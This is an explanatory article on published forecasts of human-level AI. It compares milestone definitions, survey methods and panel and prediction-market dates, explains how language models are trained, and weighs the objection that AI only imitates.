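# When AI will reach human-level intelligence: the published forecasts and the objection that AI only imitates

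## What the forecasts predict, and how today's systems are trained

Human-level AI is a general term for artificial intelligence that matches people across intellectual work. Researchers, AI companies and professional forecasters publish estimates of when it will arrive, called timelines. The best timelines are probability distributions over many years, including some chance that it never arrives. The published dates run from 2027 to the second half of this century, partly because forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they are predicting different events. Today's leading systems learn from human writing, and critics argue that they only imitate it and that their test results therefore make human-level AI look closer than it is.

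Two forecasts from 2026 look hard to reconcile. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November post from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports on a survey from April and May in which the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050. AGI is a label for human-level AI and has no agreed definition.

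### What each milestone requires

A Superhuman AI Researcher exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The milestone covers a single line of work, and a system could meet it inside one company before anyone outside had used it. The Institute's AGI is much broader. It must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by the standard of 2025, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. It must be on sale, and running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The panelists forecast the year in which more than half of them would agree that such a system exists. (A footnote to the same publication words AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical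 work tasks, so even this target is not quite fixed.)

The difference in milestone seems to explain only a small part of the gap. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. TED-AI requires at least as much skill as the Institute's AGI, though it need not be cheap or on sale. The Institute's median expert does not reach a 25% chance of AGI until 2039, even assuming that it arrives before 2100. The Institute's conditions on release, price and a panel's agreement might account for a few of the years between the forecasts. The rest looks like real disagreement, though timing may matter too. After the survey but before the post, the evaluation group METR published a report on the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues name as the biggest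 single source of their new view. The blogger thezvi has also read the report but does not share their view, and in *Quickly, There’s No Time* puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets out five milestones in order of increasing capability. The first, the Automated Coder, is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The company still needs people for what the group calls research taste, which means setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A Superhuman AI Researcher can do that work too. A Superintelligent AI Researcher exceeds the company's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the company's median researcher. TED-AI extends the comparison with humans from AI research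 to virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is much better than the best humans at virtually all of these tasks, where "much better" again means twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. The step from AI research to other tasks is the least certain, because the group says its model translates research ability into general ability only very roughly.

Other milestones fit on it less neatly. The AI Impacts surveys, which have polled published AI researchers since 2016, use two. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor is reached when machines could take over every occupation. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* observes, so HLMI ought to be at least as hard to reach. Respondents nevertheless put it far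 earlier. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the latest round, reports medians of 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for the automation of every occupation, and says the researchers who ran the survey consider the reason for the gap unclear.

AGI is an even looser term. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American policy research organisation RAND, treats it as a family of concepts. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another definition requires the versatility of a well-educated adult, measured across ten mental domains; OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57%. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written at Google DeepMind, requires only median human performance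 on a very broad set of cognitive tasks. Some definitions cannot be ranked as stricter or looser than others. The one on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, includes robotic skills, which most office work does not need, but 80,000 Hours objects that it leaves out long projects and new scientific insight. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, so a very capable system that nobody used would not qualify.

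### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that a forecast can be about. A capability exists once the first system that has it is running, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment comes when widely used products and workflows include the capability. Transformation begins when the effects show up in productivity, labour markets or national security. Decades can separate these stages. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity gains across the sector took two to four decades to appear. The gaps can be much shorter for software, which spreads over existing networks, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

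The AI Futures milestones describe capabilities, while transformative AI belongs to the last stage. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI falls between capability and deployment, because the system has to be for sale at a limited price. Full automation of labor is hard to place. Sarma and colleagues treat it as requiring economic deployment, but the survey question, as Portfolio reports it, is about when automating every occupation becomes possible.

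### Medians, percentiles and conditions

A forecaster's median date is the year by which they give a 50% chance that AI will have reached a given milestone. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the years by which they give a 10% and a 90% chance. In the AI Futures Project model of December 2025, Eli Lifland's forecast for the automation of coding had its 10th percentile in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90th percentile in 2085. The median is five years after the 10th percentile but more than fifty years before the 90th. When a distribution is this lopsided, the single most likely year (the mode) usually falls before the median. Readers of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about superhuman AI, often missed this distinction. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were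 somewhat later.

The Institute's 2050 is also the median answer from a panel of experts, so about half of them gave that year or a later one. The 2027 forecast is the shared judgement of a post's six authors, who write that the milestone will "likely" arrive that year but do not attach one figure to the word.

Both forecasts are also conditional, which means that they hold only on the supposition that something else is the case. The Institute's experts gave a median chance of 80% that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100, and then a date on the supposition that it does. To get the plain chance of AGI by 2050, one multiplies the two:

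0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

So a forecast with a "median of 2050" implies a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The same calculation for the experts' other dates gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median is therefore between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if the probability rises in a straight line between those dates. These figures are approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are median answers to separate questions, and the expert with the median answer to one may not have the median answer to the other.

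The 2027 forecast is conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives the milestone a 60% chance in 2027 without a slowdown, and sees a one-in-three chance of a slowdown that would rule that year out. The unconditional chance for 2027 is then 40%. A condition like this makes the published date earlier than the unconditional one.

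A conditional forecast also doesn't measure the effect of its condition. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* illustrates this flaw with elections and the economy. The same problem could arise if governments slowed AI down mainly in the futures where it was advancing fastest. AI would already be advancing less quickly in the other futures, so comparing the two groups would understate the slowdown's effect.

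### How developers make a large language model

Most of the systems whose progress drives these forecasts are large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that first learn to predict text. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections when the output is wrong.

In pretraining, the first stage, the network is given the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the piece that actually follows. A probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3, and 0.9 gives about 0.1. Repeating this over a vast body of text teaches the network grammar, facts and many patterns of argument, but the penalty measures only agreement with what the author wrote next, so a false sentence in the data counts as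 much as a true one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the science, gives the scale of pretraining as billions or trillions of examples, processed over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Most of this text, but no longer all of it, comes from people. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes how one such model was made, reports pretraining data that include records of a model using software tools. The developers converted some of these records from ordinary text, generated others in artificial environments and took others from their own earlier training runs.

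Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it on example answers, and this training, like pretraining, favours agreement with the example. They also use people's judgements of the model's outputs, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Sometimes the example answers come from a stronger model, and a smaller "student" model imitates them directly. This is called distillation, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples.

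Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks trains a model on the results of its own attempts. The model tries a mathematics or programming problem several times, a program checks each answer or runs the code, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. Nobody needs to have written out a solution, and a method that no person has ever used can earn the same reward as the textbook one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek applied this process to a base model to find and reinforce effective patterns of reasoning, with less need for human examples. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) mentions training that rewards consistent language as well as correctness, so that people can read the result.

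A model trained this way can work longer on a hard question by writing out intermediate steps, called its "chain of thought". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without such reasoning answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean.

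Developers also build systems called agents, which connect a model to tools such as a web browser or a memory, with software that lets it plan and act over many steps. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, sort the ways of getting a model to use tools into prompting, training on examples and training by reward, so models can learn tool use, too, by both copying and trial and error. The AliceAI developers tested how much the earlier stages of training matter for the later ones. They took base models with and without tool-use records in their pretraining data and gave both the same introductory training, followed by reinforcement learning. The model pretrained with the records trained more stably and reached a higher level.

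### The imitation objection in brief

Current AI systems learn from human intellectual work and reproduce work of that kind without the ability people used to make the originals. Human-level AI is therefore further off than the performance of these systems suggests.

The way these models are trained invites the objection that they only imitate. Pretraining teaches a network to continue a text as its author did, and training on example answers teaches it to match the examples. A model that then writes a good proof may have acquired something like a mathematician's ability, or it may have learned a very large stock of patterns from mathematicians' work, and a single proof is not enough to tell which. Reinforcement learning then builds on whatever the model has already learned. The result with *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* fits the suspicion that reinforcement learning works best on behaviour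 the model has already seen, though the result covers only one family of models and the use of tools, and some of the records in question were originally produced by machines.

Genewein and colleagues, who think that AI may go far beyond the human level, describe a related worry that they call the abstraction barrier. This is the hypothesis that systems which learn from human concepts cannot discover new ones from raw data. They list it as a possible obstacle between AGI and superintelligence. The imitation objection places the obstacle earlier, before AI reaches the human level, so it needs more evidence.

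The objection that AI only imitates fits reinforcement learning on checkable tasks least well of any part of this history, because the reward does not depend on resemblance to anything a person wrote. This kind of training is also playing a growing part. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, identifies four drivers of progress (pretraining, reinforcement learning, computation at run time and agent software) and finds all of them still working in October 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at run time, rather than from larger models alone. Anyone who bases the objection on pretraining has to explain those gains too.

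## Surveys of AI researchers

In 1972 the British computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 colleagues when a computing system would show intelligence at adult human level. Fewer than a third expected it by 1992, and they were wrong. Almost another third chose 2022 and the rest chose later dates, so the median answer was fifty years away. AI Impacts points out in *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list of about twenty such polls, that this median was more years away than those in recent polls, which doesn't fit the common story that early researchers were wildly optimistic.

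*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a 2012–2013 poll of 170 people in four groups. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The paper defined the term less demandingly than AI Impacts does, as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The choice of group had a fairly small effect. The median was 2040 both for people at a conference on AGI, who presumably thought the project worth pursuing, and for the 29 who replied out of a hundred leading AI researchers. The median for members of the Greek association for AI was a decade later.

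### How three answers become one date

The AI Impacts series is much larger, and its questions have barely changed since 2016. For the first two rounds, Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, and her colleagues contacted authors from two machine-learning conferences. In 2023 they expanded to six publication venues and contacted every author whose address they could find, around 20,000 people. They pay respondents, send many reminders and describe the topic only vaguely, so that people with strong views about AI risk are less likely to be overrepresented.

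According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the questionnaire randomly assigns respondents to forecast when either high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labor will arrive. It also randomly assigns them one of two question forms. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents name the years by which they give the milestone a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. In the fixed-years form, they are given the years and estimate the chance that the milestone will be reached by each. Each respondent sees the same form throughout, which reduces confusion. AI Impacts uses both forms because earlier rounds showed that such choices affect the answers.

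Either form yields three points for each person, each consisting of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes two steps from there to a single forecast: fit a continuous curve to each person's points, then combine the curves. Both steps call for judgement. For the 2016 round the researchers fitted a gamma distribution, in which the probability density at *t* years after the survey is proportional to

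t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ)

Here *k* sets the shape of the curve and *θ* stretches it along the time axis. Both are chosen to bring the cumulative curve as close as possible to the respondent's three points. Two parameters usually cannot match three points exactly, so the curve differs slightly from the respondent's answers. It also eventually approaches 100%, so it cannot represent the view that the milestone may never come.

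The researchers then took the mean of all the curves, year by year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one respondent gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2045 and another gives it 10%. The mean for that year is

(0.90 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.50

The pair's joint median is therefore 2045, although one expects HLMI well before then and the other well after. A median published using this method is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%, which can differ from the middle respondent's answer. The two figures were fairly close in the 2016 survey, for which AI Impacts gives plain median answers of 2056 or later, compared with 2061 from the averaged curve.

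### The HLMI date in four rounds

AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates below for the four rounds come from Portfolio.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Median date for HLMI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 37 |
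| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 |

Because respondents were split at random, each date comes from only some of them (1,714 of the 2,778 in 2023). AI Impacts explained in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that respondents were also asked to assume human science would continue without a major disruption, so the dates depend on that assumption.

Between the first round and the last, the forecast time until HLMI fell by 27 years. Eight of those years passed between the two surveys, and the other 19 reflect a change of opinion, or possibly a change in who replied. The largest change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. All three revisions moved the forecast earlier. People who make good use of their evidence should not be able to predict which way they will revise next, so this pattern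 suggests that researchers were slow to take in what was happening. Three revisions are too few to establish that, and each round had a different set of respondents.

A single date also doesn't show how widely the answers vary. The averaged curve for 2023 reaches a 10% probability in 2027, 50% in 2047 and 90% in 2186. This spread reflects both each respondent's uncertainty and the disagreement between respondents, which AI Impacts describes as large.

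For the latest round, the researchers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. They analysed 1,580 of these after removing people they had invited by mistake. The respondents answered at the end of 2024, so the 2042 forecast, though newly published, reflects opinions that are nearly two years old. They answered just before the period in which the methods changed most, when developers began to get more of their gains from reinforcement learning and from extra computation at run time.

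### Why full automation comes 56 years later

Respondents in the same round who gave a date for full automation of labor put it at 2098, even though HLMI already covers every task in every occupation. The instructions do not explain the gap, because respondents were told in both cases to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to set aside work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 should therefore give full automation at least a 50% chance by the same year.

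No respondent necessarily broke this rule, because none of them dated both milestones. A reader of Zvi's blog made this point about the 2023 round and concluded that the gap was a very stark framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is asked. The random split supports this conclusion, because two large groups drawn at random from the same pool should have similar views about AI. A difference of half a century therefore has to come from the questions.

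It is less clear which part of the questions causes the gap. One possible cause is that the full-automation question belongs to a set about particular occupations, including AI researcher. Someone who has just thought about real jobs may remember how many awkward parts they have, whereas "every task" is easy to accept in the abstract. But the survey also asks about specific tasks, and according to Rose-Hulman's *Thousand Authors*, a set of class slides on the 2023 results, respondents expected all but four of the 39 tasks to be achievable within ten years. If thinking about particulars were enough to make forecasts later, these dates should have been late too.

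The word "automation" may also make respondents think of adoption, despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues read the milestone that way, so a busy respondent could easily do the same. Respondents may similarly picture HLMI as a laboratory event with slow consequences, and so put the end of human occupations decades after it. In the 2016 round, as reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent gave only a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty. That picture of HLMI would explain the answers but would not make them consistent with the definitions. According to Portfolio, the survey's researchers think that the definitions and the phrasing may each account for part of the gap.

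The gap used to be wider. The forecast date for full automation was 2164 in the 2022 survey, about 105 years after HLMI, and 2116 in the 2023 survey, 69 years after. Even so, asking nearly the same question in different words still changes the date by 56 years, while everything that happened in AI between 2016 and the end of 2024 changed the HLMI date by 19. The respondents probably don't have a worked-out view that either question simply records. Their median answers for full automation in 2016 look like rough orders of magnitude: 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%.

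Newspapers and forecasters mostly quote the HLMI date, which is earlier than the date for full automation. AI Impacts acknowledged in 2022 that its headline figure was biased because it left out the answers on full automation. Pooling the latest answers from the group asked about HLMI and the group asked about full automation would give a median between 2042 and 2098, depending on the shape of the curves and the weight given to each group. The trend is more reliable than the dates themselves, because the wordings have stayed the same and any bias each one introduces should be roughly constant. Both dates have moved earlier since 2022.

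Other wordings have produced still later dates. The economist Robin Hanson informally asked about ten AI experts how far their own subfields had come towards human ability in the past twenty years. About half of the answers were between 5% and 10%. At 10% every twenty years, covering the whole distance would take 200 years. Hanson's question has the advantage of asking experts about progress they have seen. But his sample was tiny, and answers to similar questions in the 2016 survey did not appear at first glance to imply such long timelines. AI Impacts adds that nobody has analysed those answers carefully.

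### Who replies

With a response rate of 10% or 15%, the people who reply may differ from those who don't. One commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who are not worried about AI would never open the survey. AI Impacts has a fairly good answer on extinction risk. The invitation does not mention risk, about 95% of those who start the survey finish it, and people who had hardly thought about the social effects of very capable machines gave the same median estimate of that risk as everyone else.

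These checks provide less evidence about dates. The available evidence suggests that non-response made the forecasts slightly later, whereas critics usually fear that it makes them earlier. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as the average invitee to reply, and those who did reply expected HLMI earlier.

A larger omission is that the AI Impacts sample probably has too few researchers from the companies that build the most capable systems, as the survey's researchers acknowledge. AI Impacts takes its addresses from venues where those companies have published less and less. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. A sample with a proportionate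 share of company researchers would therefore probably give earlier dates, though 25 interviews are too few to tell how much earlier.

Those dates would not necessarily be more accurate. Company researchers see unreleased systems and know what is planned, but they also chose to work on the project, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Experts don't always give earlier dates than non-experts. In a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, the median date was 2061 among 200 AI experts and 2039 among 548 non-experts.

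### The survey's own milestones

Nobody can check the HLMI forecasts yet, but the survey also asks about smaller achievements, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but teachers were already dealing with essays by chatbots in 2023. The median date for solving a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. If the mathematical results that AI developers announced in 2026 hold up, AI may have done this almost three decades earlier than forecast.

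A single early achievement does not show that a median forecast was wrong. A respondent who gives even odds by 2054 also gives some chance to 2026, and about half of a large set of well-judged forecasts should come true before their median dates. A fair test would count how many do. If respondents in 2023 judged well the 35 tasks they expected within ten years, at least half of those tasks should be achievable by 2033. If nearly all of them are achievable long before then, the respondents were too cautious. The two cases above suggest that they were, but the cases are hand-picked and both concern written work, where language models are strongest. HLMI also includes physical tasks, which neither case tests.

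The respondents' answers on mathematics and HLMI are again inconsistent. The mathematics date falls twelve years after the latest date for HLMI, 2042, yet a machine that does every task better than people would presumably have to be better at mathematics too. A critic might conclude that 2042 is too early, because respondents expect mathematics to take longer. If the 2026 results stand, they suggest instead that the mathematics date is too late, since AI would have reached that milestone before HLMI.

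### Numbers without reasons

The survey's published timeline is a curve that averages respondents' numerical forecasts without including their reasons. A late date might come from a respondent who believes that language models only imitate, one who expects a shortage of chips, or one who has barely considered the question, and the averaging treats all three alike. Neither the late answers nor the shift to earlier dates therefore shows how many respondents accept or reject the imitation objection. AI Impacts itself says that there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable and recommends using them as rough estimates.

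A small, more recent poll comes closer to asking for reasons. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes the poll, in which the outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. In total, 68 of the 103 said that AGI already exists or would arrive within five years. Yet 54 of the 103 also said that reaching AGI takes a fundamental breakthrough.

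These two groups must overlap, because 68 and 54 add up to 122. At least 19 respondents therefore believe both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it is already here or will be within five years. With so few respondents, the poll is weak evidence about researchers in general, but it shows that a forecaster can accept that something fundamental is missing and still give an early date.

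## Forecasting panels, prediction platforms and company leaders

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which produced the 2050 date for AGI, asks the same people new questions every month, so researchers can follow each person's record over time. They can't do this with the AI Impacts surveys, because each round reached a different set of people. Many of LEAP's questions have an answer within a year or two, and anyone can then check the forecasts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain that public arguments about AI rarely lead to forecasts precise enough to prove wrong. They recruited 339 experts from industry, academia and policy to make forecasts that are.

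LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) uses "expert" broadly. The 277 experts who answered the second round of questions were 97 policy researchers from think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. This mix suits a milestone that covers every non-physical occupation, since a computer scientist has no special knowledge of an accountant's work. It also means that the median expert probably doesn't train AI models. The same questions were also answered by 58 superforecasters, who earned the name by predicting geopolitical events unusually well, and 1,022 members of the public.

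### The LEAP panel's date for AGI

In the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047, three years before the experts'. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The superforecasters gave that a median chance of 80%, which implies a chance of about 40% that AGI arrives by 2047.

Superforecasters used to expect powerful AI later than this. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament they gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. They gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. The 2060 and 2047 forecasts define the milestone differently, and only the 2047 forecast is conditional on the milestone arriving. Without that condition, the superforecasters' new median falls some years after 2047, so their opinion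 has changed by less than the thirteen years between the two dates.

The panel also rates how much AI will matter by 2040, on a scale devised by the American forecaster Nate Silver, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases are small, but they reflect changes of opinion rather than a change in who answered.

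The LEAP question depends on a majority of the panel recognising AGI, so panelists have to predict their colleagues' judgments as well as the technology. A panelist who expects a qualifying system in 2040, and thinks it will take five years for a majority to recognise it, should answer 2045.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises a similar question, in which the Institute asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would describe progress as "rapid". The Institute then treated the answers as the probability of rapid progress, which can be a very different number. A panelist who gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and expects everyone to recognise it if it comes, should think the most likely percentage is zero. The Institute corrected the wording of its report and maintained that the main findings stood. The AGI question is about the probability of a single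 event, so it does not have this flaw, but the answers still depend on what panelists think other panelists will accept.

Panelists also give written reasons for their forecasts, and one of them, Todd, has gone over his own in public. When he joined the panel in August 2025, AI had been improving faster since 2024 than before, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last. He often chose a number halfway between the two trends, and the faster one continued. He also reckoned in percentage points where he should have reckoned in ratios. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Suppose that a test score goes from 2% to 4% in six months. Three more doublings would bring it to 32% after another eighteen months, whereas adding two points every six months would bring it only to 10%. (The doublings have to stop before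 100%, so this method also fails in the end.)

The ninth round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, turned to catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on AI models.

### Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. Users submit predictions, revise them when they like and earn scores for accuracy. The site combines the predictions into a community forecast, a median that gives newer predictions more weight. Users have a rule of thumb that about √*n* new predictions are enough to move the median substantially on a question with *n* forecasters. The harder of the site's two AGI questions has about 1,900 forecasters, so 44 of them might shift the forecast even if nobody else updated. Users also have less reason to be careful on these questions than on most, because they cannot earn a final score until AGI arrives.

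The easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, is about a system that can do what a typical college graduate finds easy. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes some of the tests. The system must solve the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from an image and without special training. It must also explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A single system must pass every test and explain how it works. Developers have little commercial reason to try an old video game, so the forecast date partly depends on when someone will choose to do so.

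The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), includes a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose the machine. According to a copy of the question on Manifold, another forecasting site, under the same title, the judges can send images and audio as well as text. The system also needs expert knowledge in various fields and enough robotic skill to assemble something complicated from a demonstration or written instructions.

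The median dates have moved as follows.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| December 2024 / February 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Forecasts made in December 2024, October 2025 and June 2026 each put weakly general AI two years away. The date forecast in 2023 has passed, and the question is still open. The forecast date for the harder milestone slipped by more than three years during 2025, then moved more than two years earlier between June and October 2026. It is now only seven months from the date forecast in February 2025.

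Named forecasters changed direction in the same way, but sooner. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), a post from a company that sells forecasting tools, charts their dates for the automation of most purely cognitive work. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and several others moved their dates later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. The Metaculus median for the harder question had hardly changed by June, so the community seems to have followed these forecasters some months later.

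Opinion changed quickly, as Wiblin (2026) describes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Wiblin recorded a video about why experts' timelines had grown longer, but opinion shifted before he could publish it. Unlike the dates in the AI Impacts surveys, which moved earlier every time, these forecasts have moved in both directions, as one would expect from people who respond to evidence. But moving three years later and then most of the way back within twenty months looks like an overreaction to recent news.

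In the latest Metaculus values, from 26 October 2026, the middle half of the distribution for weakly general AI runs from September 2026 to November 2029. Oddly, this means forecasters gave a 25% chance that it had arrived by September, a month earlier. Some may think that an existing system qualifies but nobody has tested it yet, and others may not have updated their forecasts.

A third question asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligence will come, and the median answer is 28 months. Adding this to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first *general* AI system. Adding medians gives only an approximate date, and just 357 people answered the superintelligence question. The robotic requirement may also explain part of the discrepancy, since a system could be highly intelligent without being able to do physical tasks. Even so, probably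 few users have compared their answers to the three questions.

### The safety leaders' survey

A narrower group answered a survey in February 2026 for the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and the study of existential risk. Fifty-nine respondents agreed to have their answers published. The middle half gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by a year between roughly 2032 and 2037, and a 25% chance by a year between about 2028 and 2032.

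The safety leaders agreed far more closely than respondents to the AI Impacts survey of 2023, where the middle half of the median dates for full automation ran from around 2045 to beyond 2120. Part of the difference comes from the safety leaders' milestone, which was less strict than one that requires machines to do *all* tasks. Forecasters differ most about the last few tasks. The choice of respondents probably matters more. Someone who expects AGI in 2090 has less reason to make a career of AI safety. People who do work in the field read the same arguments and talk to each other, so their 59 answers are much weaker evidence than 59 independent opinions would be.

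### Company leaders' dates

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has brought his forecast forward by about four years in ten months. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, suggested around 2030 in May 2026, and said two to three years in an October interview with *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine. The Free Press Journal (2026) warns that outlets disagree about his earlier figures, and *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine gives three to five years as his estimate from earlier in 2026. The sources agree, however, that his forecast has moved closer.

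Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes Hassabis from January 2026 as saying that human-level intelligence requires every cognitive ability humans have, including the ability to invent a new theory of physics or a new genre of art. Hassabis also required physical skill and said that current systems were nowhere near meeting this standard. By the Free Press Journal's account, he still means the full range of human cognitive abilities, so his definition has not obviously changed even though his forecast date has moved a long way.

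Tom's Guide attributes part of Hassabis's new confidence to progress with agents. In April, however, he still listed continuous learning, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved problems. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, shares Hassabis's January definition but does not expect AGI this decade.

Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, while full AGI can do everything human minds can, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI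 capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. If minimal AGI comes in 2028, his forecast implies full AGI between 2031 and 2034. Hassabis, whose definition of AGI is close to Legg's full AGI, expects it several years earlier, in 2028 or 2029, although both founders presumably see the same unreleased models.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in Davos in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years. That means between early 2027 and early 2028, though FutureSearch's chart shows his forecast moving later during 2025. Unlike Hassabis's milestone, Amodei's could be met even if a few people still outperformed AI or a few tasks remained beyond it.

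According to Hassabis's interviewer in Davos, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called AGI "underdefined" in late 2025 and wished that everyone would agree it had already gone by. He has been more specific about AI research. TechCrunch reported in October 2025 that he expected OpenAI to have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. Executives at OpenAI and the chip company Nvidia have declared that AGI exists, which Legg thinks is premature.

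### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

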